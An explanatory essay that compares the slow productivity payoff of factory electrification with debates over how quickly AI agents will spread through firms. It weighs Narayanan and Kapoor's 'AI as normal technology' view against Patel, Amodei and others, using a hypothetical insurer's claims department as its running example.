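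Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept every shaft and belt. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft (group drive). A few had already put a separate motor on each machine (unit drive), but this became the most common method only after the First World War. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

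Replacing the steam engine saved little money. Fuel or purchased electricity accounted for roughly 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so it reduced total costs by less than 1%.

The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. With a motor on each machine, manufacturers could place machines in the order the work moved through them. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. Buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up heavy shafting, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker advocated electric drive, and manufacturers with disappointing results had less reason to report them, so the typical gain was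 probably smaller.

The gain appeared suddenly in the national figures. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. Its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few unusual industries can't account for the change. Electric motors already supplied over half of the driving capacity in 1919, so factories had adopted electricity well before the gain appeared.

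One reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked, and tearing them down to gain a better layout was usually unprofitable. A shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962. Unit drive was easier to use in new buildings, and companies built many of those in the 1920s, when investment was high.

Toolmakers and power companies also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57% by 1919, after utilities had built large power stations and connected their networks. Some utilities also helped customers reorganize. Devine reports that Detroit Edison offered in 1905 to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free.

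Rising wages also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress later restricted it. After 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a stronger reason to use labor well, and they became choosier about whom they hired. David and Wright argue that these labor-market changes and electrification reinforced each other. We therefore can't tell from the factory record how long electrification would have taken to raise productivity if wages had stayed low.

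### Why reorganizing can make productivity look worse

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) explains why a useful new technology can seem to lower productivity before raising it. To benefit, a firm must redesign its processes and train its staff. Workers doing this make fewer products, and the results of their work, such as a better procedure, don't appear on the balance sheet. Statisticians count the workers' time but not the procedure, so productivity seems to fall. Later the procedure helps the firm produce more, and because nobody counted it as an input, the firm looks more productive than it is.

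Suppose an insurer's claims department has 100 employees who settle 100,000 claims a year. For two years, 20 of them set up AI agents, write new rules and train their colleagues instead of settling claims. The department now settles 80,000 claims a year, so its measured productivity falls by 20%. But if the new process is worth as much as the claims those 20 employees would have settled, the department's true productivity hasn't changed.

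After the rebuilding, all 100 return to claims and settle 130,000 a year. Measured productivity is 30% higher than at the start, but part of that gain is a return on the earlier work. If renting an equivalent process would cost as much as settling 10,000 claims, true productivity is 130,000 divided by 110,000, or about 18% above its starting level.

| | Claims settled per year | Measured productivity | True productivity |
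|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| During two years of rebuilding | 80,000 | 80 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 130,000 | 130 | 118 |

The measurement error follows a J-shaped curve, first falling below zero and then rising above it. For the whole economy, the dip continues as long as investment in hidden assets grows faster than their stock. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep investing. Research and development has almost reached this point, but software hasn't. In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if the hidden assets associated with computer hardware and software are counted.

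Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the size of these assets from the stock market. If a firm's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they attribute the difference to hidden investment. This works only if share prices are about right. If investors were too optimistic about technology firms, the method would also count the excess as hidden capital. For AI itself, they found a small but growing effect, which they thought was unlikely to explain most of the slowdown in growth during the 2010s.

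The J-curve is one explanation for why so many executives report using AI without any effect on productivity, but it applies only to firms that are rebuilding how they work. An insurer that gives its staff a chat assistant and changes nothing else is not in the curve's early productivity dip, and has no reason to expect the later rise.

### Whether latecomers can catch up

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding extends the argument about electricity to the economic rise and fall of countries. He argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, rather than by inventing them or dominating a few new industries (summarized in Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools across more industries and gained more. Japan dominated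 consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy.

Ding attributes these differences mainly to education and training that give many people the engineering skills to apply the technology. Ding judges the United States better placed than China to benefit from AI because AI engineers are more widely spread through the US economy.

The reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, mostly accept that diffusion has had too little attention. However, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding doesn't specify in advance what makes a training system effective, so he risks inferring its quality from the country's success. Ding concedes that the form of effective training has varied, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but replies that its function has stayed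 the same.

Horowitz suggested in 2018, with caveats about computing costs and reorganization, that military AI could spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces if it stayed close to commercial AI. Ding and Dafoe's theory leads them to disagree. They argue that buying a dynamo does not electrify an army, and they expect general-purpose technologies to preserve or even widen the gaps when the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industry.

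The two positions partly describe different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Many armies can buy a technology commercially at about the same time, but some may then take decades longer than others to absorb it. Horowitz's prediction that the gaps will narrow therefore holds only if weaker armed forces can reorganize quickly as well as get access quickly. There are examples of both outcomes in the history of electricity.

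Britain and Japan caught up, though Russia fell behind. David and Wright report that Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and that by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as much as American ones. By 1930 Japan's transition was more complete than that of the United States, despite relying entirely on borrowed technology. Many small Japanese weaving workshops had never used steam, so they had no shafts to remove when they switched from hand looms to power looms with small electric motors.

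This counts against the theory that a lead lasts because the leader has more engineers. Followers could copy methods that American firms had taken decades to work out. But countries that caught up in using electric motors did not always catch up in productivity. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that British schools and employers were less prepared to supply the workers that electrified factories needed, which fits Ding's emphasis on training.

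### Which causes of delay apply to software agents

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timeline, its period of slow military development could last until around the 2050s, about forty years after the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They acknowledge some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner. The forecast predates the agents now on sale, and it depends on the causes of electricity's delay applying to AI.

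Physical plant is the clearest difference between electrifying factories and deploying agents. An insurer can start using agents without demolishing a building, and it can run the old and new processes side by side for a month to compare them. A factory owner could not easily do that with two layouts. Old software can still slow adoption as old factories did. If a twenty-year-old policy database works and nobody fully understands it, the insurer has a good reason to leave it alone. Physical plant also causes delays wherever agents have to control machinery, as in warehouses or shipyards.

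The supply of electricity was a serious obstacle because utilities had to build power stations and lines before most factories could buy cheap power. Agents reach customers over the internet, which already exists. Developers need data centers and chips, and a shortage could raise prices, but customers don't each have to wait for a new cable. Connecting an agent to a company's records still takes work, as wiring a factory did. Agents can sometimes avoid this work by using the same screens as employees, whereas lathes built for belts often needed new parts before a motor could drive them well.

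A shortage of engineers slowed electrification throughout, and Ding's theory depends on this more than on anything else. Unlike electricity, agents can supply some of the missing skills themselves. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If so, a country or firm with few AI engineers may be less handicapped than Russia was in 1914. But an agent can't easily supply knowledge that experienced claims handlers have never written down, and someone at the insurer has to be able to judge the agent's work.

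The organizational causes of delay do apply to AI agents. American naval officers opposed radio because it threatened their authority, and managers have similar reasons to oppose agents. Manufacturers also took years to see that electric motors could do more than replace steam engines. A claims department is at the same early stage if it uses agents to draft the same letters for the same supervisor to sign.

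Computers are a closer precedent for AI agents than electric motors are, because they also required little demolition. David and Wright write that personal computers spread through American offices in the 1980s without much change in how people worked together. Computers made it easier to produce attractive documents and presentations, and companies generally began with the uses that required the least reorganization. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and their effect appeared there only in the following decade. Companies were therefore slow to absorb computers even with few physical obstacles, though personal computers, unlike agents, could not help with the reorganizing.

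David and Wright warn against using one technology's timetable to predict another's. But the forty-year figure is probably too long for an organization that already has a cheap supply of agents, because it includes decades when factories couldn't buy cheap power. Electrification gained momentum in the United States only between 1914 and 1917, when electricity prices fell, and most of the productivity surge was over by 1929. Those twelve to fifteen years include the time it took to put up new buildings. Britain completed its switch to electric motors less than a decade after work on most of its grid began, but it had an American example to copy. Insurers that adopt agents now don't need new buildings, but few have a finished example to follow.

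## The view that institutions will set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that people and organizations will decide how quickly AI changes things, and that the change will be slow even if the models improve very fast. The term doesn't imply that the effects will be minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

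The economist Tyler Cowen, the trading firm Citadel Securities and Michael Horowitz have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Together, their arguments rest on five premises. Each describes a separate source of delay, so refuting one would not refute the others.

### Premise 1: a capability is not the same as its use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, people's decisions to adopt those products, and diffusion, a term they use broadly enough to include absorption. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, trials with real users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the later reorganization. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence about the first stage only. For example, GPT-4 reportedly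 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, makes the same distinction for governments. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz argues that people who expect human-level AI to transform war often assume that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. Horowitz fears that American companies will lead the world in AI while the US government lags in using it, because of bureaucracy, budgeting and the relationship between the executive and Congress. China might benefit from the technology sooner, even if it gets it later.

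The growth of chatbots is the obvious evidence against this view. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay, that social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until other people join, and that Netflix started with few titles and required a subscription. They also argued that ChatGPT's growth slowed once the curious had tried it, since it apparently had only 200 million users a year later. That second argument now looks weak, because OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

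Their better argument is that people can have access to AI and still use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. More recent evidence is thin but supports the same conclusion. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for about an hour and a half a week, or roughly 4% of a forty-hour week.

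The "thinking" models also show how quickly depth of use can change. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose a suitable model for each question automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that use of the slower models then rose dramatically. Hundreds of millions of people had seemed slow to adopt these models partly because the menu was badly designed. This fix worked because nobody had to change their job, so we can infer little from it about how fast an insurer could rebuild its claims department.

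### Premise 2: high-stakes uses need reliability that only field experience can show

The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to argue that testing before deployment misses errors that matter.

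Self-driving cars show how long it can take to find such errors. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because developers had to make them safe enough for slightly harder roads before they could collect the data for the next improvement. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra separates the time developers spend waiting for data from the time they spend finding people willing to be test subjects.

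Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, presented measurements of AI agents' reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a company can give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Most tests don't distinguish these cases, so Narayanan's team measured whether agents were consistent, coped with small changes in their surroundings, and could tell if they had succeeded, and whether people could undo the damage when they failed. In models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

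But if agents are unreliable, capability is setting the pace, not institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the two limits are connected, because agents become reliable through use and organizations decide how much use to allow. This reply is convincing for cars and hospitals, where trials put people at risk. It is weaker for insurance claims, because an insurer can safely test an agent on past claims. Still, Epic's tool had also done well in tests before it was used on real patients, so the insurer would want to check some live claims as well.

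Another piece of their evidence is less persuasive. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They treat this as a lag of decades. But a simple formula may predict such behavior almost as well as a modern model, and it is easier to explain in court, so some of these organizations may not be behind at all.

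### Premise 3: much working knowledge is tacit

An insurance claims handler may know which garages inflate their estimates, even though no one has written it down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can learn such things only by doing the work, separately in each industry and sometimes in each organization. Companies may also refuse to share sensitive records with an AI developer, and in fields such as health care the law may forbid sharing them.

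The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks developers can overcome this by paying enough people to record themselves doing a job and adding the recordings to the next training run. This seems likely to work for skills that thousands of people share, such as assessing a dented door. It would help less with learning about the garages, since a recording made at one insurer doesn't contain information about another insurer's suppliers. A recording also may not show why a handler made a decision.

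In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that better models don't remove the work of building a product. As evidence, they pointed out that social media companies surround their recommendation models with perhaps a million lines of other code, much of it written by hand. This example is now dated because agents can write much of that code. But somebody still has to decide what the code should do, and that decision often depends on unwritten knowledge.

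### Premise 4: the changes around the technology take years

Electrification is the main precedent for this view, since factories gained little from electric motors until they changed their layouts and working practices. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that individuals take a long but fairly predictable time to learn a tool, while the timing of changes that require many parties to act together is much harder to predict. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are well known.

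Citadel Securities made a version of this argument to investors in February 2026, under the heading "Recursive Technology ≠ Recursive Adoption". It argued that AI may help to build better AI, so that its abilities compound, but that companies' use of AI doesn't compound in the same way, because integration is costly, regulators respond, and the last companies to adopt have the least to gain. According to the passage quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), adoption follows an S-curve: it starts slowly, speeds up as costs fall, and then levels off. This is a good reason not to assume that rapid adoption will continue forever, but an S-curve can take five years or fifty, so its shape alone doesn't show that adoption will be slow.

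Offsetting Behaviour, an economics blog, accepts that existing firms are slow but questions whether they would survive. New firms could organize themselves around AI and take the existing firms' customers. Suppose a new insurer with 50 employees and many agents wins a fifth of the market from companies that together employ 10,000 people. A survey of workers would find that only about 0.5% relied heavily on agents, even though those workers and their agents handled 20% of the claims. Statistics that suggest slow adoption could therefore miss a good deal of change.

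The blog's own evidence suggests this has limits, since firms with very different productivity have long coexisted in the same industries. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, adds that much of the economy doesn't work like a market. Much of the American economy is already governmental or government-subsidized, and Cowen expects these parts to use AI badly and late, giving university faculty senates as an example. Economists have long observed that sectors whose productivity rises slowly tend to take up a growing share of spending, an effect they call cost disease, so the share of these parts will grow as AI makes everything else cheaper.

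Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. So even if institutions set the pace at which AI's benefits arrive, that offers little protection against deliberate misuse. Their proposals for dealing with misuse depend on building up society's defenses.

### Premise 5: more intelligence moves the bottleneck elsewhere

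Cowen imagines that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The number of new drugs then depends on how quickly the Food and Drug Administration can approve them, and an even better AI would only lengthen the queue. Employees who hate AI or a shortage of energy could also be the obstacle.

Cowen makes the point more strongly with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Cowen's version, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole group. Kremer's slightly milder version multiplies the quality of each step, so one weak step reduces the value of all the others.

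Suppose an insurance claim goes through five steps, ending with a supervisor's approval, and a mistake at any step spoils the result.

| Who does the work | Calculation | Claims handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People do all five steps, each 90% reliably | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| An agent does four steps 99% reliably, and a person does one | 0.99⁴ × 0.9 | 86% |
| A perfect agent does four steps, and a person does one | 1⁴ × 0.9 | 90% |
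| An agent does all five steps 99% reliably | 0.99⁵ | 95% |

The first agent brings a large improvement. Replacing it with a perfect one adds less than four percentage points, and the insurer would gain more by training the supervisor to be right 95% of the time. This is why Cowen thinks most of the extra intelligence of future models will be wasted when they work with people.

The last row shows the argument's weakness. If the person is now the weakest part of the process, the insurer has a strong reason to remove them. Cowen's conclusion holds only while something keeps people in the process, and theahura sees no reason AI could not manage other AIs.

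Narayanan thinks people will stay because most jobs involve more than the part AI does well. In software, people decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If agents did that part instantly, the rest would still take two thirds of the original time, so a team could produce at most one and a half times as much. But this limit also depends on agents not doing any of the other two thirds.

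Narayanan also thinks people *should* stay in charge, and would consider a future in which AI runs companies dystopian even if the AI behaved well. The prediction therefore depends partly on a political choice that nobody has yet made. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve every action, either that person starts approving them without real scrutiny or the arrangement loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which need fewer people. If these work, they would protect safety but also remove some of the human bottleneck that slows the transition.

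The limit in the drug example is also less rigid than it looks. If AI proposed better candidates, more of them would pass their trials, and the same number of trials would yield more drugs. Regulators can also change the trials. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize people who identify such a bottleneck and stop there, and they ask whether testing can be made faster, for example by doing some of it in computer simulations.

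### What would count against the view

One reader of *AI as Normal Technology* asked what could refute its thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, all count as normal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, makes a similar objection. It cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether that is normal.

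The authors have invited this criticism. In their 2025 guide to the essay, they call their thesis "almost tautological", because its core is only that AI has its effects when people deploy it, many steps after a new capability appears. They also write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anybody's opinion of it. Almost nothing could refute a thesis that weak, but it also doesn't imply that the transition will take decades. To show that, they need the five premises and some estimate of how long each delay lasts.

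They write that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Narayanan likewise defended the framework in 2026 "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. But he also argued that a laboratory could achieve self-improvement without quickly putting people out of work, so achieving it would not by itself prove the thesis wrong.

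The original essay makes two firmer predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But these test the essay's ideas about the limits of intelligence more than its ideas about institutions. A better test of the timescale would be the share of work that agents do in places such as hospitals, courts and ministries. If agents were doing most of it by the early 2030s, the essay's estimate of "decades" would be wrong, however one defines "normal".

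### How the forecasts fared in 2026

Economic statistics have mostly fit the slow view. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their views on safety, accepted their economic argument in the spring. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. In November, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

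Some evidence goes against this view. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in November in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report gives AI as a possible cause. But white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, which was long before agents could do much office work, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

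Cowen's forecast, the most specific, is that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, though Cowen calls this "very much a guess". If growth would otherwise have been 2%, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than without AI. An extra half point of growth is hard to see in a year or two of data. A quiet 2026 is also weak evidence about whether change will take decades, because people who expect an abrupt transition in 2029 would also have predicted a fairly quiet 2026.

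Recent results cast more doubt on the prediction about forecasting. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate summer comparison, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction technically still holds, since a tie is not a meaningful lead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If so, the bots should now stop gaining. If the bots pull clearly ahead in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about this limit.

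The authors first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but AI as Normal Technology later acknowledged a real reason for it. People had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections improved, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. The authors think this has made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster.

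Their account of software has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that coding agents had been adopted rapidly and that AI was shrinking the part of the job that involves writing code. But he said the rest of the economy had not really started to reorganize around AI, and he still expected that to take a couple of decades.

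The largest change concerns self-improvement, which the original essay discussed only briefly. Narayanan now considers it achievable in the laboratory, at least in some forms. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organization, STABL, partly to look for early warnings of self-improvement. They have asked agents to do open-ended AI research and had experts review the resulting papers, which the experts rejected. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

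## The view that capable agents will remove the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to take decades because they doubt that better models will overcome the obstacles to using them. Their opponents think a good enough agent would overcome most of those obstacles, for four reasons. An agent that learned on the job could join a firm as a new employee does. Agents could do the integration work themselves. New firms could replace the ones that fail to change. Finally, the rewards could grow so large that organizations would accept risks they now avoid.

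### Agents as new employees

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote in June 2025 that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it was hard to get the models to do ordinary human work, not because managers were stodgy. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for the podcast, such as one to pick good clips from a transcript, and rated the models five out of ten at such tasks, with no improvement from practice. A human editor learns over months what the audience likes, but a model loses most of what it picked up when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

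Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissed slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for what models can't do. He noted that companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. He argued that an AI worker with human abilities could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies, and that a company that liked one could order more. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued that human-level AI could join the economy immediately, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do.

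Patel's evidence is that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while the AI laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude smaller. This overstates the gap, since Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, or one three-thousandth of $30 trillion. Revenue is also a poor measure of ability, because laboratories compete on price. If an agent does $50 of work for $1, the laboratories' revenue will stay far below the wages the agent replaces, however widely companies use it.

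The argument is convincing for work that a company has already separated from the rest of its operations. If an insurer pays an outside firm to transcribe phone calls, it can switch to an agent as soon as the contract allows. Simple replacement also saves more money than it did with electricity. A factory that swapped its steam engine for motors driving groups of machines typically cut its costs by less than 1%, whereas an insurer that swapped its claims handlers for agents would save most of their wages. But if the insurer changed nothing else, a claim would still take about ten working days, nearly all of it waiting. Agents that fit into existing jobs could therefore replace many workers quickly without making the service much faster.

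The comparison with immigrants is less convincing. A surgeon who moves to the United States may have all the necessary skill and still spend years requalifying before being allowed to operate. A department of 100 can hire five people a year without changing how it works, but if it replaces eighty handlers with agents, it has to change what the other twenty do. Copies of one agent may also misread the same clause in every policy, whereas human handlers make different mistakes.

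Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a better counterexample in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A developer at a large company could install Claude Code as easily as a developer at a startup. Yet startups adopt such products many months earlier, because a large company's legal, security and compliance departments have to approve them, and its executives have to justify the cost and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. Both groups can buy the same agent, so the agent's limitations can't easily explain the delay, though it may work less well on a large company's old code. However, the delay is still much shorter than decades.

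Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that white-collar jobs would be automated within about five years even if AI stopped improving, because it is easy enough to collect training data on each task. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. If Bricken is right, the models of mid-2025 were already good enough to build on, and most of the remaining work was collecting data, building products and getting companies to use them.

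Patel still argues, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), that agents can't do whole jobs as competently as people while they depend on notes written between sessions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also considers continual learning a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the June 2025 essay, thought that agents failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused. Greenblatt also suspected that further training on examples would fix the podcast tools, and that nobody had yet made this easy to do. If so, the problem was with the product rather than the model or the customer.

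Amodei told Patel that agents may not need continual learning to be worth trillions of dollars. A model can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and coding agents already learn much of what they need by reading a company's code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a new employee has to learn. A claims handler's knowledge of which garages inflate their estimates may not be written down anywhere.

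Continual learning would also bring back some of the organizational work that capable agents are supposed to remove. One advantage claimed for AI workers in December 2025 was that a company could order copies of a model it had already vetted. In August 2026 Patel pointed out that a single check before release isn't enough for a model that changes every day, and suggested monthly or quarterly inspections. After six months in a claims department, an agent might have picked up the handlers' bad habits along with their skills, and the insurer would have to supervise it much as it supervises people. Patel also expects laboratories to withhold their best models from companies that don't allow training on their sessions. An insurer would then have to decide whether to let a laboratory train on its customers' medical records.

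### Agents that do their own integration

Byrnes's immigrants find out where they are useful and arrange the rest themselves, without waiting for someone to redesign the economy around them. A capable agent might similarly document how an insurer handles claims, connect the old policy database and train the staff. Amodei described this work to Patel as "fiddly". A company has to change security permissions, manage the effects on its staff and rewrite old software that checks new code before release. Amodei said the model can rewrite the software, but somebody has to tell it to.

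The time this saves depends on how much of the delay is technical. The following figures are invented. They describe an insurer that takes two years to let agents settle simple claims, completing each step before starting the next.

| Work | Without agents' help | With agents' help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the process and connecting the database | 9 months | 1 month | Getting access, finding unwritten rules |
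| Testing on past claims, then on live ones | 4 months | 2 months | Waiting to see which decisions customers dispute |
| Training the handlers | 2 months | 1 month | Practice |
| Agreeing on a budget, settlement limits and liability | 5 months | 5 months | Negotiation between people |
| Talks with the regulator and the staff | 4 months | 4 months | Other people's timetables |
| **Total** | **24 months** | **13 months** | |

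Even if agents did everything in the first three rows instantly, the project would still take nine months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can become.

Agents could probably shorten the times in the last two rows a little. Regulators and executives often wait for evidence, and an agent could compare its own decisions with the handlers' on 50,000 old claims before the next board meeting. An agent could also draft a rule that lets it settle claims of up to $5,000, but somebody with authority over the insurer's money has to adopt it. Security permissions are a similar problem. An agent can't map a database until someone gives it access, and the security team will first want to know what it is going to do there.

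Liability is a large part of why doctors don't hand their decisions to chatbots. AI as Normal Technology lists malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation as safeguards against this. It also cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The survey predates today's agents, so it is weak evidence about what doctors would do now. An AI developer could also take on liability by promising to pay for its agent's mistakes, and an insurer might then accept the agent much sooner. But to price that promise, the developer would need to know how often the agent makes mistakes on real claims and how much they cost, which takes time to find out.

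Deploying an agent can also require employees' consent. In Germany, for example, works councils have a legal say over software that can monitor employees. Even where staff have no such rights, an agent depends on their cooperation. It can interview every handler about the garages at any hour, but handlers who suspect that they are training their replacement may not tell it much.

AI as Normal Technology objects more broadly that the parts of a job AI takes over are seldom the ones holding up the work. Earlier software has already sped up much of what was easy to speed up, and what remains is slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. It also notes that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers. Some have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalized advice about pesticides. If agents could do their own integration, OpenAI would have less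 reason to send people. But this was in 2025, with weaker agents, and the engineers may also help to sell the product. It would be useful to know how many engineer-hours AI companies now spend on each new customer. If that number is falling fast for equally difficult projects, agents are probably taking over the integration work.

### New firms that replace slow ones

Offsetting Behaviour raised the possibility that a new insurer could start with agents and have nothing to reorganize. The main theory of why established companies might not respond in time comes from Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's 1990 paper *Architectural Innovation*.

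Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together. An architectural innovation changes how the components fit together but leaves the components themselves much as they were. Established firms find this hard because they are organized around the old arrangement. Their departments match the components, and their engineers have learned whom to ask and what they can safely ignore. These habits save time until the arrangement changes. The firm may then not notice which habits are out of date, because every component still looks familiar.

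Their main case is the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Early machines pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. Later ones left a tiny gap between mask and wafer, which reduced damage but made the machine's accuracy depend on how the gap-setting mechanism worked with the other parts. Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the early machines, added a gap to its existing design. When customers complained of inaccuracy, Kasper blamed how they used the machine. Canon brought out a machine redesigned around the gap, and Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded it was a copy of their own. Canon went on to dominate that generation of machines.

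An insurer could make the same mistake with agents. It might buy separate agents for the departments that receive, assess and pay claims. Each department would work faster, but claims would still wait between departments. A new insurer without these departments might use a single agent from the first phone call to the payment.

Canon, however, was an established camera company from a neighboring industry, not a startup. The company that displaces slow insurers may likewise be a bank or an online retailer with plenty of money and millions of customers.

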